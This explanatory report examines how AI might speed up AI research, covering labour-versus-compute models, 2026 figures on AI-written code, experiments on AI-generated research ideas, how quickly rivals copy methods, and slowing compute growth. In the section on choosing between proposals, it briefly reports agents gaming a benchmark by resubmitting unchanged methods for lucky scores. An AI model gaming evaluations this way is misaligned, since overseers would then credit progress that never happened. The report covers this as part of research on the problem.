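| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
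| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading company today | A leading company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of work each calendar year, but experiments seem to them to take 50 times as long, as if they had a fiftieth of the chips.

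Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster has to explain why companies today happen to have about as much labour as they can use.

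One possible explanation is that companies choose their mix of labour and chips. If NormalCorp has already balanced the two, losing labour would hurt it more than gaining labour would help. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it.

The substitution formula can produce this asymmetry. SlowCorp has about 15 person-years of labour, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and no adjustment for quality, SlowCorp would achieve about 1/130 as much as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would achieve only twice as much as NormalCorp. Someone can therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp and that AutomatedCorp would not be much faster.

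Greenblatt doubts that the balance matters much because, as Davidson also argues, extra chips still help after years of enormous growth in compute. A commenter replied that near-frontier experiments may be the input that matters. On that view, if nobody had been allowed to run experiments larger than those of 2012, companies might now have more compute than their staff could find uses for.

Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could aim for smaller final runs. If it planned for 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, it could run many tests near full size. He estimated that it would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research became many times faster. Smaller runs wouldn't help with methods that work only in larger models, though, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

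### How much code AI now writes

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of the growing use of AI to automate AI research. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. In 2026, companies began publishing numbers relevant to this disagreement.

Anthropic has published the most on this. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a securities filing that puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the two reports count different things.

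In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI reported in its July 2026 launch post for GPT-5.6 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The 100-fold figure doesn't show whether coding now takes half of OpenAI's research compute or a thousandth.

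Even so, OpenAI's decision is evidence against the claim that labour has no value without more compute for experiments. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, but it evidently thought some of them would be more useful for writing code. A company would also make this choice if agents let it get more out of each experiment.

More code doesn't bring proportionally more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had raised their productivity 1.4-fold to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham's team finds the size of these self-reported gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

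An eightfold rise in code can come with a much smaller gain in productivity. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56% of the time, which is a 1.8-fold gain. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only twofold. Some of the extra code may also be programs that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

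### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. According to the report, AI is automating some parts of the process while people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

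AI wrote most of the code, progress continued at about its old pace, and the company credited the one unusually good model partly to additional chips. People who emphasise compute would predict roughly this. However, "organisational investment" could include better management or more researchers, so the company's explanation doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effects of those changes.

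In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems, and says it also contributed to a faster launch schedule.

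The two accounts may not conflict. "Major" and "significant" have no agreed size, and an executive might call a 20% speed-up major while a safety assessor called it insignificant. Kavukcuoglu also spoke later, when agents may have been doing more of the work. Faster launches are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release models more often without improving them more each year. The October report is probably better evidence because the company had set out to assess acceleration and had an index to check against.

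An outside measure confirms that Google improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the company's intelligence index. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class, came out more than seven months earlier and scored 30. But Argon only equalled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Google was partly catching up. Argon also generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, against 27,000 for Astra, so some of its score may come from the extra compute it used to answer. One improvement on an index can't show acceleration, because that requires a comparable rate from an earlier period.

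### How large a jump to expect

Even if AI had made research labour twice as productive, the effect might have been hard to see. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling its productivity makes algorithmic progress 2^(1/3), or 1.26, times as fast. A 1.4-fold productivity gain, the low end of METR's survey, makes it 1.12 times as fast. With either figure, an annual efficiency gain that would have been threefold becomes fourfold at most, and outside estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a threefold gain from a tenfold one. Capability would speed up by even less, because it also depends on training compute. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain would make algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, which a company with a good internal index might notice within a year.

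The 2026 record therefore rules out only the strong claim that programming was nearly the whole constraint. If it had been, an eightfold rise in code should have made research several times faster, and neither of Google DeepMind's accounts suggests anything like that. Most people who emphasise ideas mean insight and judgement about what to test rather than the work of writing code, and the figures for code don't measure insight or judgement.

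AI's abilities were also uneven in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but had low success rates on complex debugging. If debugging and judgement remained mostly human work, they could have limited progress, just as compute for experiments could. Researchers have separately and directly tested how well AI systems generate research ideas.

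The effects also take time to appear. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of its research in February suggests that AI took on a substantial role only during the spring and summer. Argon appeared at the end of September, so if Google's experience was similar, people did much of the research behind it before agents could contribute much. Any large benefit would show up first in models released in late 2026 or 2027.

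The supply of chips kept growing over the same period, so a jump in progress would not have shown that labour had been the constraint. Steady progress is ambiguous too, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have supplied part of the extra effort needed to keep up the old pace. In that case, Google DeepMind's index would have risen more slowly without AI's help, even though the company saw no acceleration.

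## Experiments on generating, choosing and carrying out research ideas

To succeed with a research idea, researchers usually have to think of a method, judge that it deserves a test, and make it work. Any of these steps can hold research up. Noam Shazeer had invented and built multi-query attention by 2019, but his tests on small models gave little sign of how useful it would become. Researchers have since studied the three steps separately, mostly by comparing AI systems with human experts. AI systems easily produce plausible proposals. Judging proposals is harder, and human experts also do it poorly when they have only a written plan. When tests take few resources, however, AI agents can find good methods by trying a large number of them.

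### What happened when experts carried the ideas out

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

A proposal can look novel and still fail, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested some of the ideas in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They gave 43 experienced researchers one idea each, chosen at random within a topic the researcher had picked. Human experts had written 19 of these ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Participants could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote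 a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

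Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. Harsher reviewing can't explain this, because the human ideas' scores barely changed on three of them. Careless work on the AI's ideas probably doesn't explain it either, since reviewers gave both groups' code the same average quality score.

After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of the differences was statistically significant. Si and colleagues found significant differences on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but that test is less reliable because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it is only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

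The result reflects the reviewers' ability to judge ideas in advance as much as the quality of the AI's ideas. Reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones, but after the experiments they rated them 0.7 points less effective than the human ones. In most cases, scores before and after the work were only weakly related. The AI ideas that had sounded more exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them.

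Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so its weaknesses are little evidence of how good current models' ideas are. The reviewers' difficulty is more likely to remain. Finding out how good an idea was took over 100 hours of skilled work, so nobody can test every idea.

### About 150 attempts per problem

By 2026, AI agents could do much of that work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

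Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

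Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received a score, and tried again. The agents could not use the benchmarks' questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then built and tested it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

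Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation moved each score by about 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

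Still, the agents' methods did more than exploit noise. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

All this took little compute. At half an hour each, 150 training runs use 75 chip-hours. If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, that is about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scoring the models and running the agents took additional compute. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for the full 48 hours cost $960. A researcher at $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for a single idea.

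The experiment also tested whether a good starting idea matters. The team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, because so many attempts followed the first idea that its source made little difference.

Human ideas still mattered, because the agents relied heavily on published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though this compares only two runs. When a second AI model rejected proposals that weren't new enough, the two winning methods were more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks, but one did worse in a broader test of behaviour.

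### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge research proposals without help from experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and felt strongly confident, and an AI model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

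The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely above chance and no other model clearly beat chance.

The human figure of 77% also overstates how well the experts judge proposals, because it covers only pairs chosen for being clear. When the experts first compared proposals written for the same question, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. They had about six minutes per proposal. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

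In recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations that an experiment could settle, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable, which testing would not resolve.

A model that scores low on this test disagrees with experts, but it may not be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment were also experts, and their first impressions predicted little. But at least one of the models' errors looks like a real flaw, because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

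Designing a good study and deciding which research matters may be different skills. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the reverse. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, this test penalises good ideas that nobody published.

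### When tests can replace judgement

If ideas are easy to produce and hard to judge, a developer can either test more of them or get better at choosing. Suppose, as before, that one idea in twenty works, so a developer with no judgement needs 20 tests for each success. Now suppose someone screens the ideas first and is right about 77% of them, good and bad alike. Of 100 ideas, about 4 of the 5 good ones and 22 of the 95 bad ones pass, so each success takes about 7 tests. With 60% accuracy it takes 14. (*TASTE* measures choices between two proposals, so its percentages only illustrate the effect.)

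The value of the screening rises with the cost of a test, so cheaper compute makes good judgement less valuable. When a test costs $2 for half an hour on a chip, better judgement saves $26 per success, and it makes sense to test everything, as Chen's agents more or less did. At $10 million a test, the same judgement saves about $130 million, which helps explain why companies pay so much for it. In at least one case, more compute also improved judgement directly. Fable 5's accuracy on *TASTE* rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

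Testing can replace judgement only if the test measures the right thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research is hard to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Making more attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one could then make matters worse by selecting for errors the test misses. Even with clear benchmarks, Chen's team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

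Most of these experiments are also far smaller than frontier training. Chen's team came closest to that scale when it had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But this was a short adjustment to a model that Anthropic had already trained at great expense, so it provides little evidence about finding a better way to train one from the start.

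A developer could not search for such a method the way Chen's agents did, because 150 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $3.3 billion at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. That is two thirds of what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024. Developers therefore test most ideas on smaller models, and someone still has to judge which results will hold at full size.

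## How often AI ideas are found independently or copied

After one AI company demonstrates a new method, its rivals often have something similar within months. Some were already working on the same idea, while others started only after seeing that it could work. Without the original discoverer, the field would have lost little if rivals were about to find the idea anyway, but it might have lost a good deal more if they needed the demonstration. In the best-documented recent case, two Chinese companies roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months later, although OpenAI had published very little about how it worked.

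### Counting discoveries made twice

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had collected 264 cases, proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that when a discovery had only one discoverer, others would usually have made it if they hadn't been beaten to it. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists rediscovered them.

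Lists like these show that people can make the same discovery independently, but not that they usually do, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts at a proper count. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists submit protein structures to a shared database before publication, so it also records the teams that came second. More than one team had independently worked out the structure of 2.9% of the proteins. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

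Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long the world would wait for a missing idea. If the chance of someone else publishing it is 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or 60%. At 10% a year, it falls to 12%.

Important ideas are probably much more likely than average ones to be found independently. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved also received more citations over five years than papers on other proteins (26 against 17). Clancy concludes that an idea has plenty of potential discoverers if people can see in advance that it will matter, but may have none if its importance becomes clear only afterwards.

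Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, are more confident that breakthroughs are inevitable. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had each displaced an earlier one, meaning that later papers cited the new paper but not its main predecessor. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. By this measure, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made the same discovery, because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's theorems. But two papers can displace the same work without containing the same idea, and the second may have learned from the first. The measure can also miss a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other, as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out.

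### What the record leaves out

All these counts miss people who would have found an idea a year later but read the published paper first and worked on something else. The forum thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* suggests Claude Shannon's information theory as a discovery nobody else was close to, because the nearest earlier work was 20 years old and lacked the central ideas. That may be right, but after Shannon published in 1948, nobody had any reason to invent the theory again, so it is impossible to know whether someone else would have invented it by 1955.

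It is also easy to overestimate how inevitable discoveries are, because ideas that nobody has found leave no record. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. He therefore thought a discovery was inevitable only under certain conditions, including that enough competent people were working on the problem.

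The selection problem is partly avoided in Cold War mathematics, because American and Soviet mathematicians had limited access to each other's work. Clancy cites Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Evidently, a large community of able researchers can miss a useful idea for decades. However, it isn't clear that the sudden arrival of Soviet work greatly improved American mathematics, so the most important ideas may have crossed the border earlier or been discovered on both sides.

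### Two independent discoveries in AI

AI researchers post their papers online within days of finishing them, so near-simultaneous discoveries are easy to date. On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images by compressing examples into a short code and reconstructing them. The code is partly random, which had made such networks hard to train. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing each random number as an average plus a spread multiplied by noise, so that training could adjust the average and the spread. Three researchers at DeepMind posted the same solution four weeks later. Kingma and Welling later noted in their paper that the other team had worked independently.

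If neither team had known of the other, losing one of them would have delayed the method by about a month, though the delay is rarely this easy to estimate.

In May 2015 a Swiss group posted highway networks, in which signals can skip layers through adjustable gates. That December, a team at Microsoft posted residual networks, which leave out the gates and add a layer's input to its output. The simpler version won that year's main image-recognition contest and became standard. The Microsoft team called the Swiss work concurrent, but it cited that work and had seven months to read it before publishing. The two groups may well have started independently. Residual networks would probably have appeared at about the same time without highway networks, although the dates alone can't prove this.

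### How rivals matched OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the model placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. It credits a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI also reported that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each answer. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it rewarded the model.

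OpenAI released only a few sentences about how it trained o1, so outsiders had to guess the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, Nathan Lambert tried to work out the method from what OpenAI had released.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi Team posted a paper on its own reasoning model two days later. Both teams reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 and described methods simpler than many people had expected.

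DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains that the company first trained a version called R1-Zero without any human-written solutions. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers. The training software then gave each attempt a score:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. Suppose r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for right attempts and −0.58 for wrong ones. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek later added a few thousand written examples, mainly because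 R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

Kimi Team (2025) also rewarded long written solutions in *Kimi k1.5*. It did without three more complicated techniques: searching through a tree of possible steps, training a second network to predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out, and grading each step separately.

OpenAI's rivals therefore learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked at scale and would keep improving with more compute, but not how to do it. This gave them a reason to use weeks of chip time on the method, which a company that doubted it in August 2024 would have been reluctant to do. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one had.

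Knowing that o1 worked probably helped DeepSeek less than it would have helped a company starting from nothing. DeepSeek's researchers had published the scoring formula in early 2024, months before o1. Others were also close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which combined reinforcement learning with generated mathematical data, in the same line of work. Alibaba released that model a week after o1, too soon to have copied it. Without o1, a model like R1 would plausibly have arrived only a year or so later than it did.

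The scoring formula may explain why several companies could succeed at about the same time. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, only 15% of groups of 16 would contain a right answer. At the 15.6% success rate DeepSeek's model started with, 93% would, assuming all problems are equally hard. Better starting models therefore made the method much easier to find.

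DeepSeek may also have had indirect help. It says the web pages used to train its starting model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add them deliberately. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times as much. But the figure for o1 is speculative, and much of R1's saving in compute came from the efficient design of DeepSeek-V3.

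The four months between o1 and R1 also understate OpenAI's lead, because it had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, and he finds this believable. If so, the time a rival takes to release a product is a poor guide to how long it took to copy the idea.

Copying became even easier after DeepSeek published R1's method and weights. By May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had surveyed multiple attempts to reproduce the model.

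### AlphaFold 2 in seven months

An academic team nearly reproduced a DeepMind breakthrough with far fewer resources. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system only in outline. Outsiders knew that it used attention (the central mechanism of the transformer) to compare related protein sequences, and that a single network turned sequences into a final shape. They didn't know its detailed design, what it was trained to optimise or the other innovations in its training.

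On 15 July 2021, the day DeepMind published its methods for AlphaFold 2, a team led from the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, its predicted protein structures scored 80.3% on a measure of how well they matched the true ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute.

This suggests that a demonstration and a rough outline were enough for a strong team to get most of the way to DeepMind's result. It doesn't show that anyone could have done it, because the academics were experts who had worked on the problem for years. The remaining ten-point gap presumably came partly from the details DeepMind had kept to itself and partly from its additional compute.

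### Published ideas that nobody used

Other ideas spread slowly even though anyone could read about them. In March 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues published the diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little at a time. Its early pictures were unimpressive, and few people followed it up. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method by a different route. In June 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training, used a better network and produced excellent images. Diffusion soon became the standard way to generate pictures.

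A shortage of compute can't easily explain the five-year wait. The 2020 team trained its model of small images in under 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight V100 chips. A well-equipped laboratory could have done something similar in 2015 with older chips and more time. Researchers seem to have lacked a reason to keep working on a method whose first results looked poor. If Ho, Jain and Abbeel had worked on something else, Song and Ermon would probably have made the method succeed before long. But if all five had worked on something else, the method could have been delayed by years.

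Multi-query attention wasn't widely adopted until models grew larger, and players of a text game were using chain-of-thought prompting about eighteen months before a famous paper described it. Published ideas can therefore spread more slowly than secret ones that have visibly worked. People copied o1 and AlphaFold 2 quickly because their results were so impressive.

### Would someone else have invented the transformer?

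The transformer is the obvious candidate for an AI idea whose absence would have delayed progress by years. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and OpenAI built the first GPT model on it within a year.

Other researchers were already close to the transformer before Google published it. Researchers in Montreal had added attention to a translation system in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that kept attention but replaced the LSTM with a design that chips could train in parallel, which was also one of the transformer's main advantages. The Google team took the bolder step of building almost the whole network from attention.

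Forethought argues that growing compute would soon have revealed the transformer anyway, because its advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. In 2026, even a terrible implementation might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and nobody would need good judgement to notice a gap that large.

The argument works with much smaller numbers. Sanderson and colleagues found that the original transformers needed 20 to 50 times less compute than the best rival translation systems. A clumsy version that lost nine tenths of this advantage would still have needed two to five times less, enough to attract attention. In 2017, Google and Facebook were already training translation systems large enough for the difference to show, so the argument doesn't depend on the enormous growth in compute that came later.

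However, a large advantage helps people recognise a good design only after someone has tried it. Forethought also takes the growth of compute for granted, although companies bought many of the chips because transformers kept improving with scale. With only LSTMs, companies might have had less reason to build such large models, and the advantage would have taken longer to become overwhelming.

Even so, a delay of one to three years in inventing the transformer seems more likely than a decade, given how many groups were experimenting with attention. The field would also have caught up on much of the missed progress quickly, because a transformer invented in 2020 could have been trained with far more compute than the 2017 version and so would have been more useful from the start. A rival design might have allowed some of the same progress in the meantime.

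### Typical delays

Rivals can start work on an openly published method within days if its results are convincing, and the main delay is then training a model with it. Meta released a large mixture-of-experts model just over three months after DeepSeek-V3, though it may have planned the design earlier. The delay can be several years when the published results are weak or the models are too small to benefit, as with diffusion and multi-query attention.

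In the two good examples of a company demonstrating a result without explaining it, others took about four and seven months to reproduce the result. The average is probably longer, because both results had obvious value and clear tests of success, and because failed attempts to copy a secret method rarely become well known enough for anyone to date them.

Nobody can measure how long rivals take to find methods that companies never mention. Rivals would have to find these without knowing that they work, as the two variational autoencoder teams did, which might take a month or 20 years. A rival that finds one will probably keep it secret too, so five companies may have made the same discovery without outsiders knowing that any of them had.

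## What happens to progress if compute growth slows

Researchers developed all of modern AI's methods while the supply of compute was growing fast. That growth has slowed since 2023, and several things could slow it further by 2030. If it does slow further, better methods would account for a larger share of progress, but they probably couldn't keep it at its old pace. How much progress would be lost depends mainly on whether researchers could keep finding improvements at the same rate with fewer new chips for experiments.

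### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

The total stock of chips has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

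OpenAI's compute has grown even faster, roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It could grow faster than the world's supply because it used only 10% to 15% of the AI chips in operation, which left plenty to rent. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in three. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply.

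### What could slow it further

The most obvious limit is money. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world output.

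Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which further growth would depend on savings or outside money. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

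Developers also need power and buildings. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than in 2025. A typical one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build, so adding ten gigawatts would cost around $380 billion.

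Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted in 2025 that larger projects would take longer to complete and that investors would expand in steps, checking that one round had paid off before starting the next. So far, though, the record for computing capacity at a single site has kept doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

Local opposition has stopped some projects. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that at least 20 American data centres were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. The $85 billion is about a ninth of what the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have had a fairly small effect so far.

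Chips are scarce too, and the price of renting them rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. But supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters.

Export rules mostly affect China, which has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips made there. The United States has received 72%. Tighter rules could therefore hold back Chinese developers without slowing global compute growth much.

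### Sutskever's age of research

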